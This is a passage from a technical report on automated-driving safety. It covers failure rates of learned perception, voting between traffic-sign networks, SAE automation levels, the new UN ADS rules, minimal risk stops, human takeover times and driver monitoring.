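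The new model predicted clearly better than a constant failure rate when the bad weather came in two blocks of 50 seconds, but only about as well when it lasted throughout. With two blocks, the last 20 seconds fell in bad weather but only 80 of the preceding 180 seconds did, so a rate averaged over those 180 seconds could be too low by more than half. A car driving through patches of fog would produce the same pattern.

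The model still makes some strong assumptions. It treats camera and lidar errors as independent once the weather is known, although both sensors can miss the same object for other reasons. It also assumes a constant rate of primary errors because safety standards such as ISO 26262 require consistent performance. This justification is weak because a strict development process does not make a dark coat as easy to detect as a bright one. The simulation could not fully test either assumption because it injected detection errors at random.

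### Voting between networks

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and a vote among the programs' outputs determines the result. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) applied the idea to three neural networks of different design and used an FMEA to weight their votes.

Their FMEA lists eight failure modes, including late output and no output, but the analysis concentrates on confusions, in which a network reads one sign as another. They rated the severity of every possible confusion as 0, 1 or 2, and converted these ratings to scores of 0, 1 and 10. Reading a limit of 60 km/h as 120 is rated 2. To get a network's risk score, they multiplied each confusion's severity score by how often it occurred in testing, then added the results. Networks with lower risk got more weight. Some ratings are questionable.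 For example, reading a stop sign as "go right" is rated 0, although it could send the car into crossing traffic.

All three networks learned from the same German collection of sign images. The researchers used half of the 12,630 test images to set the weights and the other half to compare the methods:

| Method | Accuracy | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet alone | 94.17% | 45 |
| VGG16 alone | 97.37% | 20 |
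| EfficientNetB0 alone | 98.13% | 17 |
| Majority vote | 97.88% | 17 |
| Weighted vote using confidence scores | 98.40% | 11 |

The weighted vote made a third fewer severe errors than the best single network. On a new random split of the test images, however, it reduced them only from 16 to 14, so the true benefit may be small.

The majority vote can be wrong only if at least two networks are wrong. If the networks' errors were independent, that would happen for about 0.3% of images, or 19 of the 6,315. The vote was wrong for 2.1%, or about 134, seven times as many. Some signs are too blurred or badly lit for any network to read easily, and training on the same images probably gave all three similar gaps. Networks of different design share failures much as redundant sensors do, so multiplying their error rates would badly overstate the safety of the combination.

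Gao and colleagues also made small changes to the images, calculated to mislead the networks. The stronger of their two methods lowered the best network's accuracy to 55% and the weighted vote's to 62%. The weighted vote reduced severe errors from 118 to 48, but a majority vote made 338, far more than the best network alone. Deliberate attacks lie outside ISO 21448, but the result shows that voting can fall far short when one cause affects all the networks.

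### Whether a learned component has a failure rate

The idea of a failure rate applies much less clearly to a network than to a radar. As with other software, any such rate would depend as much on the roads the vehicle drives on as on the network itself.

Clustering makes the rate harder to estimate. Pan, Hong and Xie reanalysed 479 disengagements (occasions when a self-driving test car left automated mode) from four companies in California between December 2017 and November 2019. If the events were independent, the monthly counts would scatter around their trend with a variance equal to the mean. The variance was twice the mean for Waymo and three times the mean for Pony AI. Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month, but the fall was indistinguishable from no change after allowing for the extra scatter. Changes in routes or the fleet could have caused this scatter, and it would be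 wrong to treat each event as independent evidence.

Updates can also introduce new failures while reducing the total. Suppose the old version of a network misses 100 of 10,000 test pedestrians and the new one misses 60, including 20 that the old version detected. Years of safe driving with the old version past people like those 20 are then weak evidence that the new version is safe around them. Pan, Hong and Xie hold that evidence remains valid only while the system and its operating conditions stay materially the same. They recommend treating each update as a repair, running new tests on whatever it affects and comparing failures before and after.

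One response is to estimate a separate rate for each scenario instead of a single overall rate. Each rate depends on how often the car meets the scenario and how likely a dangerous miss is when it does. The figures below are illustrative.

| Scenario | Encounters per hour | Probability of a dangerous miss | Dangerous misses per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped car in lane, dry day | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ |
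| Stopped car in lane, rainy night | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Person in lane, dry night | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ |

The total is 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. In a country with four times as many encounters on rainy nights, it would be 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ with the same software. If the manufacturer excludes rainy nights from the ODD, and the pilot reliably recognises them, the total falls to 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. A single figure would not show these differences, or that people in the lane at night contribute ten times as much risk as stopped cars on dry days, although the pilot encounters them a thousand times less often.

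Splitting the rate also makes testing easier. To show with 95% confidence that the pilot misses fewer than 1% of people at night, engineers need about 300 encounters without a miss. That would take 30 million hours on the road, but they can stage 300 encounters on a test track. But 300 runs with the same dummy on the same track are closer to one observation than to 300, so engineers have to vary the coat, the lighting and the position.

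Conditional rates also have problems. Scenarios can be divided without end, and a category such as "person in lane, dry night" still mixes easy cases with nearly impossible ones. More seriously, a list of scenarios contains only the known ones. An overall rate measured on real roads includes unknown-unsafe scenarios in proportion to how often they occur, which is the best argument for keeping one. Regulators and insurers also need an overall rate to judge whether the risk is acceptable. The ASIL hardware targets cannot serve as the limit because they do not cover errors that occur when nothing is broken.

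Relying on the total alone seems worse than relying on the scenario estimates alone, because the total stops being valid whenever the roads or software change and doesn't show engineers what to fix. But the two are most useful together. If the pilot's fleet recorded 4 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous misses per hour and the listed scenarios accounted for only 2.1 × 10⁻⁷, then either some of the listed estimates would be too low or nearly half of the misses would come from unlisted scenarios.

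## Driving automation levels and who responds to a failure

Whether the motorway pilot loses its radar or overlooks a person in the lane, the outcome depends on who or what is supposed to cope. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually known by its number, J3016, sorts driving automation largely on that basis. It defines six levels, and five questions are enough to place a feature:

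1. Does it steer or control the speed continuously, responding to the road and traffic? If it does neither, it is Level 0. Automatic emergency braking belongs here because it intervenes only for a moment.
2. Does it do both at the same time? If it does only one, it is Level 1.
3. Does it also watch the road and respond to whatever happens there? If not, it is Level 2.
4. Does it also perform the fallback whenever one is necessary? If not, it is Level 3.
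5. Does it work only within a limited ODD? If so, it is Level 4. A Level 5 feature can drive wherever and whenever a typically skilled person reasonably could.

Automation levels describe individual features, so the same car can have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking. The car's level at any moment is that of the feature in use.

### One radar failure at three levels

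Suppose a manufacturer builds the motorway pilot in three versions, and the radar fails at 110 km/h.

In the Level 2 version, the driver has to watch the road throughout. The pilot may switch off at the same moment it displays a warning, as in SAE International's example of a steering feature that loses a camera. The driver then has to take over immediately. If the car 60 m ahead brakes hard just then, the driver has about 2.0 seconds to start braking.

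In the Level 3 version, the person behind the wheel, whom SAE International calls the fallback-ready user, may read but has to be ready to drive. In one of SAE's examples, the radar fails and the automated driving system (ADS) issues a request to intervene, then keeps driving for several seconds while reducing speed. If the system gives the user ten seconds and slows from 110 km/h at 1 m/s², it travels another 256 m and hands over at 74 km/h. It has to measure the gap to the vehicle ahead without its radar during that time, so even a car that relies on a person needs a second way of sensing.

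In the Level 4 version, the person may be asleep, and the driving system has to reach a minimal risk condition without help. In SAE International's example of a fast motorway feature, the car leaves the active lanes before it stops. The system may suggest that the person take over, but this is not a request to intervene because the system does not rely on the person to respond.

The Level 3 and Level 4 versions can drive equally well. Both perform the whole driving task within the ODD, and they differ only in who must respond when a failure or the end of the ODD prevents normal driving. A Level 3 feature can also be harder to build than a Level 4 one. For example, a Level 3 feature on open roads in bad weather has to cope with far more than the driverless airport shuttles that have run on enclosed tracks for decades.

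All this assumes that the pilot detects its radar failure. If the radar freezes and the software keeps using the old distance, a Level 3 system won't issue a request to intervene and a Level 4 system won't stop automatically. A Level 2 driver should still notice the gap closing, but a Level 3 user has no duty to look, and SAE International expects the ADS to monitor its own performance from Level 3 upwards. The same applies when the neural network misses a person in a dark coat. Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 therefore removes the human check on every error that the system does not detect, including those that occur when nothing is broken. This seems a bigger change than the move from Level 3 to Level 4, which reassigns only the response to failures and ODD exits that call for a fallback.

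Level 3 users must respond to vehicle failures they can feel, so they may look away from the road but may not sleep. If a tyre bursts and the car pulls to one side, the user should take over even without a request. At Level 4, the ADS must detect such failures itself. In one of SAE International's examples, a faulty brake pulls the car to the left, and a Level 4 system recognises the problem and corrects for it before bringing the car slowly to a stop.

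The fallback-ready user can be outside the car. An empty vehicle is Level 3 if a remote person has to take over driving when it fails, even if this happens only occasionally. A remote assistant who only advises the vehicle, for example that the object in its lane is an empty bag, does not change its level. The distinction matters for robotaxis because remote driving depends on a working data link at the moment something else has broken. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a paper on how vehicles leave a minimal risk condition, describes a European requirement that if a manufacturer's safety concept relies on a remote operator, the vehicle must let the operator see both its interior and its surroundings.

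### Stops that do not change the level

Level 4 requires a driving system to reach a minimal risk condition by itself whenever necessary. Suppose a motorway pilot system can pull onto a clear hard shoulder after a radar failure, but needs the driver wherever there is no shoulder. Even if 95% of the motorways in its operational design domain (ODD) have a shoulder, the system is still Level 3. SAE International also rejects labels such as "partial Level 4" and fractions such as 2.5. If the manufacturer restricted the ODD to stretches with a usable shoulder, the same hardware might qualify as Level 4.

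Many cars also have a last resort, which SAE International calls a failure mitigation strategy. If a Level 3 user ignores the request to intervene for too long, the vehicle may brake to a controlled stop in its own lane and switch on its hazard lights. A Level 4 vehicle may do the same after a failure so severe that the ADS can no longer drive, such as the loss of both main and backup power. SAE International assigns this function to the vehicle, not the ADS, and does not use it to determine the automation level. Level 3 therefore includes both cars that stop when the user does not respond and cars that simply disengage, although the latter are more dangerous.

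A minimal risk condition is harder to define because SAE International lets its form depend partly on the failure. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published an essay arguing that this makes the definition of Level 4 circular. If the condition is whatever state a damaged ADS can still reach, a system that can only stop in its own lane always achieves it. That system would then be Level 4, and no car that can stop itself would be Level 3.

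The essay proposes separate terms for the "attainable" condition, which is the best the ADS can do with the equipment it has left, and the "expected" condition, which is what a fully working ADS could do in the same vehicle on the same road. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, both conditions may be a stop in the lane, because no driver could reach the shoulder. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, a stop in the lane may be attainable, but the expected condition is still a stop on the shoulder, so the ADS has failed even if it did the best it could.

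In the running example, a Level 4 pilot that stops in a motorway lane because it has lost its radar would count as having failed, and the manufacturer could not use the car's single forward sensor as an excuse. The essay acknowledges that the line between an ADS and the rest of a vehicle is hard to draw, since a brake actuator, for instance, could belong to either. But J3016 already relies on that line to define failure mitigation, so the proposal adds little difficulty, and it prevents a poor design from being held to a lower standard.

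### Why a level is not a reliability grade

In SAE International's description, the manufacturer assigns a feature's level according to what it intends the feature and the user to do. No set of tests can conclusively establish the level. A prototype designed for Level 4 is therefore Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it, and a Level 3 user who falls asleep is still the fallback-ready user.

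A feature also keeps its level when it performs badly, because the level depends on what the feature was designed to do. A Level 4 feature that was meant to reach the shoulder but failed to do so is still Level 4. A vehicle that occasionally relies on a remote driver is only Level 3 because it was designed to rely on one.

Two features with the same level can thus differ greatly in safety. As before, a fleet of 10,000 cars loses about one radar a day. If the cars have a Level 4 pilot whose automatic fallback fails once in 100 attempts, the fleet has a failed fallback about every 100 days. With another manufacturer's Level 4 pilot that fails once in 10,000 attempts, this happens about every 27 years. A Level 3 pilot whose users missed one takeover request in 1,000 would fall between the two, so a higher level does not guarantee a better response to failure.

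Measuring the fallback directly would give the missing information. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes replacing the controllability rating, which concerns people's ability to avoid harm, with "transferability". Transferability is the vehicle's ability to switch from its main driving function to a fallback and reach a safe state in time, without creating new hazards. The proposed measurements are how long the car takes to detect the failure, start the fallback and reach a minimal risk condition, where it stops, and how often it succeeds, with a confidence interval. A success rate also has to come with the conditions under which it holds.

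The confidence interval is important because, as with staged encounters with pedestrians, a small number of tests without a failure proves little. If the fallback works in all of 200 tests, engineers can be 95% confident only that it fails in fewer than about 1.5% of cases. In the fleet of 10,000 cars, a 1.5% failure rate would mean about five failed fallbacks a year.

### Features with and without a fallback user

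New UN rules for automated driving, set out in UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, divide features into two kinds. A UN vehicle standards forum voted for the rules on 24 June 2026, according to Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The features covered include some that need a person, although news reports described the rules as being for "fully autonomous" vehicles.

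AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary from a vehicle-security company, distinguishes ADSF-1 features, which need a fallback user who takes over when asked, from ADSF-2 features, which do not. ADSF-1 corresponds roughly to Level 3, and ADSF-2 to Levels 4 and 5. Before an ADSF-1 feature transfers control, it must verify that the user is ready. If no user is available or the user does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's term for a minimal risk condition.

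This closes the gap that J3016 leaves at Level 3. After its radar fails, an ADSF-1 pilot needs enough working hardware to keep driving while it requests help and then to stop. Because ADSF-1 and ADSF-2 must both be able to end a trip without a person, they differ less in practice than Levels 3 and 4 do.

The rules are much less definite about where the vehicle should stop. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, an entry in a database of vehicle regulations, covers proposed guidance. The requirements specify when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how, or what the final state should be. Under the proposed guidance, the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, and might be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking space. On a motorway, the risks of these places differ greatly.

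GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records that SAE International proposed wording in April 2026 requiring both kinds of feature to aim to stop in a safe place that complies with traffic rules after leaving the ODD. That wording concerns ODD exits. Failures need to be addressed separately because they are harder to handle: a pilot approaching the end of its ODD normally has all its sensors, whereas one with a failed radar may not be able to change lanes safely. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), experts working on the rules also recommended leaving out an explanation of how the fallbacks of ADSF-1 and ADSF-2 vehicles differ, because they had not fully explored the differences and preferred to leave them to the next phase of work.

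Unsafe stops may go unreported. Manufacturers must report when an ADS fails to reach a mitigated risk condition that it needed. But SAE International noted in another April proposal, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, that the text does not require a report when the vehicle reaches the condition in an unsafe place or conflicts with other traffic on the way. The regulation does not define an unsafe place to stop. If this reading holds, a pilot could stop in a live motorway lane after every radar failure without the manufacturer having to report any of the stops under that heading. Regulators would lack the figures they need to judge whether such stops are acceptable.

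### The safety case

A co-chair of the drafting group told the UN forum in March 2026 that both drafts rely more on a safety management system, a safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods with pass or fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Manufacturers must also combine virtual, test-track and real-world testing, and show that the ADS can safely perform the entire driving task (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

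For the motorway pilot, the manufacturer would have to argue that the car responds safely when the radar fails, and support the argument with its failure analysis, fault-injection tests and data from the road. This approach suits a technology that varies so much between manufacturers. A standard test that disconnected the radar would reveal nothing about a car that relies on lidar, and engineers could tune a car to pass it. But the result of a review depends on the reviewers' skill. Two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same radar, and a reviewer may not notice a failure mode that the manufacturer left out.

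Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the draft GTR also required an ADS to be free from unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. The human-driver benchmark is easier to apply to ordinary driving than to failures. A person who suddenly goes blind at the wheel may have no choice but to stop in the lane. Engineers can give a car a second sensor, so it is fairer to compare a car whose radar has failed with a careful driver who can still see.

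Much of the detail will come from a guidance document that is not yet final. The working party asked for it to go to the UN forum for possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

### When the UN rules take effect

UN Regulation No. 185 was still a draft as of early December 2026, despite the June vote. It belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) received the draft from the agreement's administrative committee on 28 July and notified governments on 30 July. Unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months of the notification, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force the same day, which should be around 30 January 2027.

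The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) likewise gave January 2027 as the starting date. The regulation will not bind countries that have objected to it or said they will not apply it from that date. On the current timetable, it will take effect about two months before the guidance document can be adopted.

GTR No. 26 falls under a separate 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States. Adoption of the GTR does not directly impose duties on manufacturers. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own process for incorporating all or part of a GTR, and may notify the forum if it cannot.

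By June, China's industry ministry had finished drafting a mandatory national standard and was seeking final approval, according to Beijing Daily's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026). The standard covers the core technical content of the GTR but goes further, with more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems and a uniform set of test scenarios. The SAE levels will therefore continue to influence regulation, even though the UN rules classify features differently.

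### Do the levels invite unsafe design?

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long warned against treating J3016 as a safety standard. A car can meet the definition of Level 3 while relying on a person who is not watching the road, even if it has no way to stop when that person does not respond. Manufacturers also assign the level themselves, so they can sell a feature that handles nearly everything on the road as Level 2. The driver is then responsible for rare failures that he or she has learned not to expect after months of smooth driving.

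The numbering can also mislead. A company that has built a Level 2 feature may see Level 3 as the natural next step, even though Level 3 lets the driver stop paying attention before the car can handle every failure alone. SAE International states that the numbers are names and imply no ranking by merit or order of deployment. But the same document calls Levels 3 to 5 the "higher levels" and names the levels on a scale from "no" to "full" automation, so readers may understandably see a ranking.

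The main reply to critics is that J3016 is a vocabulary and imposes no requirements. SAE International cautions against calling a feature unsafe merely because it does not meet the definition of Level 4. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society essay makes a similar defence of Level 3. Some manufacturers are pursuing such designs, and deleting the level would not change that, so both critics and supporters need a word for them.

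This is a good defence of the definitions, but a weaker one of how people use them. SAE International says one purpose of the levels is to help settle the scope of laws and regulations, so it can expect lawmakers to use them. A law that permits "Level 3 vehicles" without further conditions would permit cars that do nothing when their users fail to respond. The fault would lie mostly with that law, and lawmakers could avoid it by adding a separate duty to stop, as the UN rules do.

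### Other ways to divide up the driving

Amnon Shashua and Shai Shalev-Shwartz of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and automated driving systems, proposed a different scheme for consumer cars in 2023. It describes a system along four axes: whether the driver's eyes must be on the road, whether their hands must be on the wheel, whether the car needs a driver at all, and whether the system must be able to perform a minimum risk manoeuvre (an automatic safe stop). Buyers can understand "eyes-off" without reading J3016, which is 41 pages long. The scheme also treats the ability to stop safely as a separate criterion, whereas J3016 covers it partly in notes and exceptions.

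Whether the driver's hands are on the wheel is less useful for analyzing failures, because a driver can daydream with both hands on the wheel or watch the road closely with neither. The term "eyes-off" also doesn't specify how quickly the driver must take over, which a Level 3 user needs to know as much as whether reading is allowed.

Koopman's alternative has four operating modes, based on what the person has to do for safety: assistive, supervised, automated and autonomous. In supervised mode the person has to watch the road, in automated mode the vehicle drives without that supervision, and in autonomous mode it needs nobody aboard to keep it safe. A fifth category covers testing with a trained safety driver. Under J3016, a supervised test car can be called Level 4 because that is what the manufacturer plans to build. The testing category is more informative for prototypes because it shows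 other road users who is preventing crashes today.

The table shows how each scheme would classify four versions of the motorway pilot. The matches are approximate because the boundaries between levels differ from scheme to scheme.

| Version of the pilot | SAE level | UN rules | Mobileye | Koopman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver watches the road with hands off the wheel | 2 | Not covered | Eyes-on, hands-off | Supervised |
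| Driver may read but must take over on request | 3 | ADSF-1 | Eyes-off, hands-off | Automated |
| Car has a driver's seat but never relies on its occupant | 4 | ADSF-2 | Eyes-off, hands-off | Automated |
| Robotaxi with nobody aboard | 4 | ADSF-2 | No driver | Autonomous |

The short labels in the two competing schemes do not distinguish the second version from the third, where J3016 is most precise. This distinction hardly matters to a person who wants to know whether they may look away, but it matters a great deal to an engineer deciding what the car must do after a radar failure. The simpler schemes therefore seem better for owners' manuals and advertising, and J3016 better for design, provided designers add the duty to stop and a measured success rate.

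### Revising the definitions

SAE developed the 2021 edition of J3016 with ISO, which publishes a technically equivalent version as ISO/SAE PAS 22736. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) named a clearer distinction between Levels 3 and 4 as the most important change, along with new terms for remote support. The clarification did not settle the matter, since the Stanford essay appeared in January 2022.

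ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) is due for another revision. ISO still lists it as published but marks it "to be revised", a stage completed on 30 October 2025. The revision could separate the expected stop from the attainable one, as the essay proposes. The essay also suggests distinguishing a feature's aspirational level from its functional level, which would give regulators a term for a pilot that its maker designed as Level 4 but that still needs a person.

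The UN rules may also change. A request listed by GlobalAutoRegs would authorise the working group on automated driving to draft amendments to both texts.

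## The human as fallback

A Level 2 driver or a Level 3 user is part of the motorway pilot's response to a failure, so engineers can analyse that person much as they analyse the radar. The person's function is to take over driving safely and in time. The table shows four ways the person can fail to do this.

| Failure mode | Example after the radar fails | Possible countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Does not notice | User has dozed off and misses a message on the display | Sound or vibration, then an automatic stop |
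| Notices late | User finishes typing a text before looking up | Longer warning, with the car slowing meanwhile |
| Mistakes the active mode | Driver keeps reading because they think the Level 3 feature is on | Clearly different displays for each mode |
| Responds wrongly | Startled user swerves into the next lane | Pilot keeps driving until it confirms that the user has control |

These failure modes have no fixed rates, because a person's response depends on fatigue, traffic, practice and the pilot itself. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers Level 2 systems, warns that drivers tend to supervise a system less as it gets better. The person is also not a fully independent backup, because low sun can dazzle the driver and the pilot's forward camera at the same time.

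Some designs make it easier for drivers to mistake which mode the car is in. ISO 23792-1, *Intelligent transport systems* (2026), the standard for Level 3 motorway systems, allows a car to switch from a lower-level feature to Level 3 without a separate command from the driver. Missing that change only means the driver watches the road unnecessarily, but a driver who misses the change back to Level 2 may keep reading while nobody is watching the road.

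### Ten seconds at 110 km/h

If the pilot issues a request to intervene and holds its speed at 110 km/h for ten seconds, the car covers 306 m. Most people respond much sooner. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants and measured takeover time from the alert or hazard to the person's first braking, steering or button press. The mean across all experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, during which the car would travel 83 m, but the means for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

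Many of the experiments compared two conditions directly. The distances below assume a constant 110 km/h.

| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s | +41 m |
| Eyes closed beforehand (few studies) | +1.19 s | +36 m |
| Visual task with both hands free | +0.29 s | +9 m |
| Sound added to or replacing a visual-only alert (few studies) | −1.41 s | −43 m |
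| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | −31 m |

People take over faster with practice, so experiments with repeated takeovers probably overstate how quickly they would respond in service. A driver whose car's radar fails after years of smooth motorway trips is taking over for the first time.

People also take control more slowly when they are given more time. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier review that found mean takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds for time budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds. The longest mean in their own data came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. A slow response when there is plenty of time therefore doesn't show that the person couldn't have responded faster, and Zhang and colleagues recommend that future research separate ability from motivation.

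Mean takeover time is a poor guide to safety because the danger comes from the slowest people. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times. Suppose that takeover times have a mean of 3 seconds and follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. About one person in 370 takes longer than ten seconds if the standard deviation is 1.5 seconds, but about one in 32 does if it is 3 seconds.

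Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, warns that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. It also cites 1,143 takeovers in vehicles from four manufacturers, whose mean times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

Takeovers in everyday driving are harder to time. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) examines Level 2 systems, where drivers often intervene without a takeover request, so it measures the driver's first action relative to the moment the system disengaged. This is a sensible substitute, but it cannot show how long a driver took to notice the problem.

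Data from customers' Level 3 cars may remain scarce. S&P Global (2026) reported that BMW was dropping its Level 3 system from the updated 7 Series and that Mercedes-Benz would probably drop its own, Drive Pilot, from the updated S-Class and EQS. BMW's head of research and development said demand was too weak to make Level 3 profitable.

### Touching the controls and understanding the road

Takeover time ends with the user's first action, even if the user has not yet assessed the traffic. For example, a user can brake after three seconds without knowing that a lorry is close behind. To act well, the user first has to look up, find the nearby vehicles, judge their speeds and choose what to do.

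A fast takeover can be a bad sign. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links shorter takeover times to harsher acceleration, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. Haste may cause the poor driving, or dangerous situations may cause both the haste and the crashes. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3* (2026) notes that faster responses can come with smaller safety margins and abrupt braking. It also notes that long, uneventful automated drives make people sleepier and less ready to respond.

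The two meta-analyses have conflicting findings on urgency. Zhang and colleagues found shorter takeover times in urgent situations, but in the review of 51 studies, urgent requests were associated with takeover times 36.7% longer. The studies may be measuring different things, since an alert can sound urgent when no collision is imminent. Until researchers resolve this, manufacturers shouldn't assume that a more insistent alarm will produce a faster response.

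Time budgets should therefore give drivers time to understand the situation as well as to move. Zhang and colleagues cite one review that considered less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another that considered 10 seconds adequate. At 110 km/h, a car travels 92 m in those 3 extra seconds. Even a generous budget may not be enough after a technical fault. TU Dresden (2022) reported that, in a study with the vehicle inspection company DEKRA, people were only partly able to take over quickly and safely after malfunctions.

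A better measure of success for the motorway pilot would be the share of users who keep a safe gap, stay in their lane and avoid a collision in the 30 seconds after a radar failure. If a test recorded only when the user first braked, someone who braked in two seconds and caused a rear-end collision would count as a success.

### The lumberjack hypothesis

More automation may make humans a less reliable fallback. The "lumberjack" hypothesis (the taller the tree, the harder it falls) predicts that a higher degree of automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but makes performance worse when it fails. One likely reason is that people lose situation awareness, their understanding of what is happening and what will happen next.

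Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the hypothesis in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, partly by citing their 2014 meta-analysis, which Linda Onnasch led. It covered 18 experiments in fields such as process control and aviation, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Because the experiments used different measures, the researchers ranked the conditions in each one and calculated a rank correlation. A correlation of +1 means performance always improved with more automation, and −1 means it always worsened.

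The average correlation was +0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for performance after the automation failed, and −0.29 for situation awareness. The pattern was strongest in six experiments in which automation went from analysing information to choosing actions, where the correlations were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. However, only two of those six experiments measured performance after a failure, so the −0.90 is weak evidence for a sharp boundary. The correlations also show only the direction of an effect, not its size, so they cannot be used to predict how many seconds a driver would lose.

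Studies of cars offer modest evidence that drivers take over more slowly at higher levels of automation. In the data from Zhang and colleagues, the average takeover time was 2.14 seconds with Level 2 systems and 2.80 seconds at Level 3 or above. The association remained when they controlled for urgency, handheld devices and visual tasks in a statistical model.

Even if the hypothesis is right, less automation is not necessarily safer. If failures become a hundred times rarer and drivers miss ten times as large a share of them, the number of missed failures still falls by 90%.

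### Objections from the nuclear control room

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, questioned whether results from simple laboratory tasks apply to complex work. In their study, licensed nuclear operators carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale control-room simulator with different degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with automation, contrary to prediction, and the expected effects on workload and performance after failures did not appear.

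Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. The failure was in a valve, while the automation, a computerised system that helped operators follow procedures, kept working. The experiment had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after a failure. With only eight crews, it may also have been too small to detect a real effect.

They also criticised the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators how important various plant parameters were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The operators' own ratings of how far automation left them "out of the loop" also agreed with the hypothesis.

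The criticisms of the sample size and the awareness measure seem strong, but they only weaken the evidence against the hypothesis and do not support it. Wickens and colleagues conceded that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and they left open whether the effect occurs there.

The argument about the valve leads to the broader question of what counts as an automation failure. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2023) argues that very narrow and very broad definitions both make predictions about human performance less informative. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (Hora de Carvalho, 2024) summarises that paper's four categories: failures of single elements, failures across a system, breakdowns in the interaction between people and automation, and human or organisational mistakes.

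Their examples include the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which a faulty sensor gave wrong data to software that then pushed the aircraft's nose down. A narrow definition might exclude these crashes because the software was working as designed. Cooke's *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* goes further by placing failures within a whole system of people and machines. This is useful for investigating accidents, but experimenters still need a specific failure to present to participants.

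The distinction matters for the motorway pilot because a frozen radar resembles the faulty aircraft sensor and triggers no request to intervene. Of the 520 average takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected, 486 came from conditions with a takeover request. Most of the evidence therefore concerns failures that the automation has detected, and it probably overstates how well people would handle undetected failures.

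### Driver monitoring

A system can monitor its driver as well as its radar. Under UN Regulation No. 171, a Level 2 system must check whether the driver has hands on the wheel and is looking at the road. Above 10 km/h, it must warn a driver who has looked away for 5 seconds, and intensify the warning within another 3 seconds. If the driver still does not respond, then within 10 seconds of the intensified warning the system must begin an automatic response that ends with the car stopped.

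These limits add up to 18 seconds, in which a car at 110 km/h travels 550 m. Even the first warning may come too late, because the driver in the running example has about two seconds to react to the braking car but can look away for more than twice that long before the system has to warn them. Monitoring can discourage long inattention, but it cannot guarantee that the driver is looking at the road when a hazard appears.

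Driver monitoring cannot show that the driver has understood the scene. Under the regulation, a glance back at the road can count as renewed attention after as little as 0.2 seconds if that is long enough for the situation, although manufacturers must also address repeated short glances away. According to the regulation, current monitoring cannot directly detect a driver whose mind is elsewhere. Monitoring may work better against the most obvious lapses, such as falling asleep, than against daydreaming or confusion about which mode the system is in.

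It is also unclear how much partial automation reduces drivers' attention. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings as mixed, with some studies showing a marked increase in glances away from the road. A manufacturer that relies on driver monitoring would need to measure how often its system misses an inattentive driver and how often it wrongly warns an attentive one, since drivers learn to ignore alerts when false alarms are frequent.

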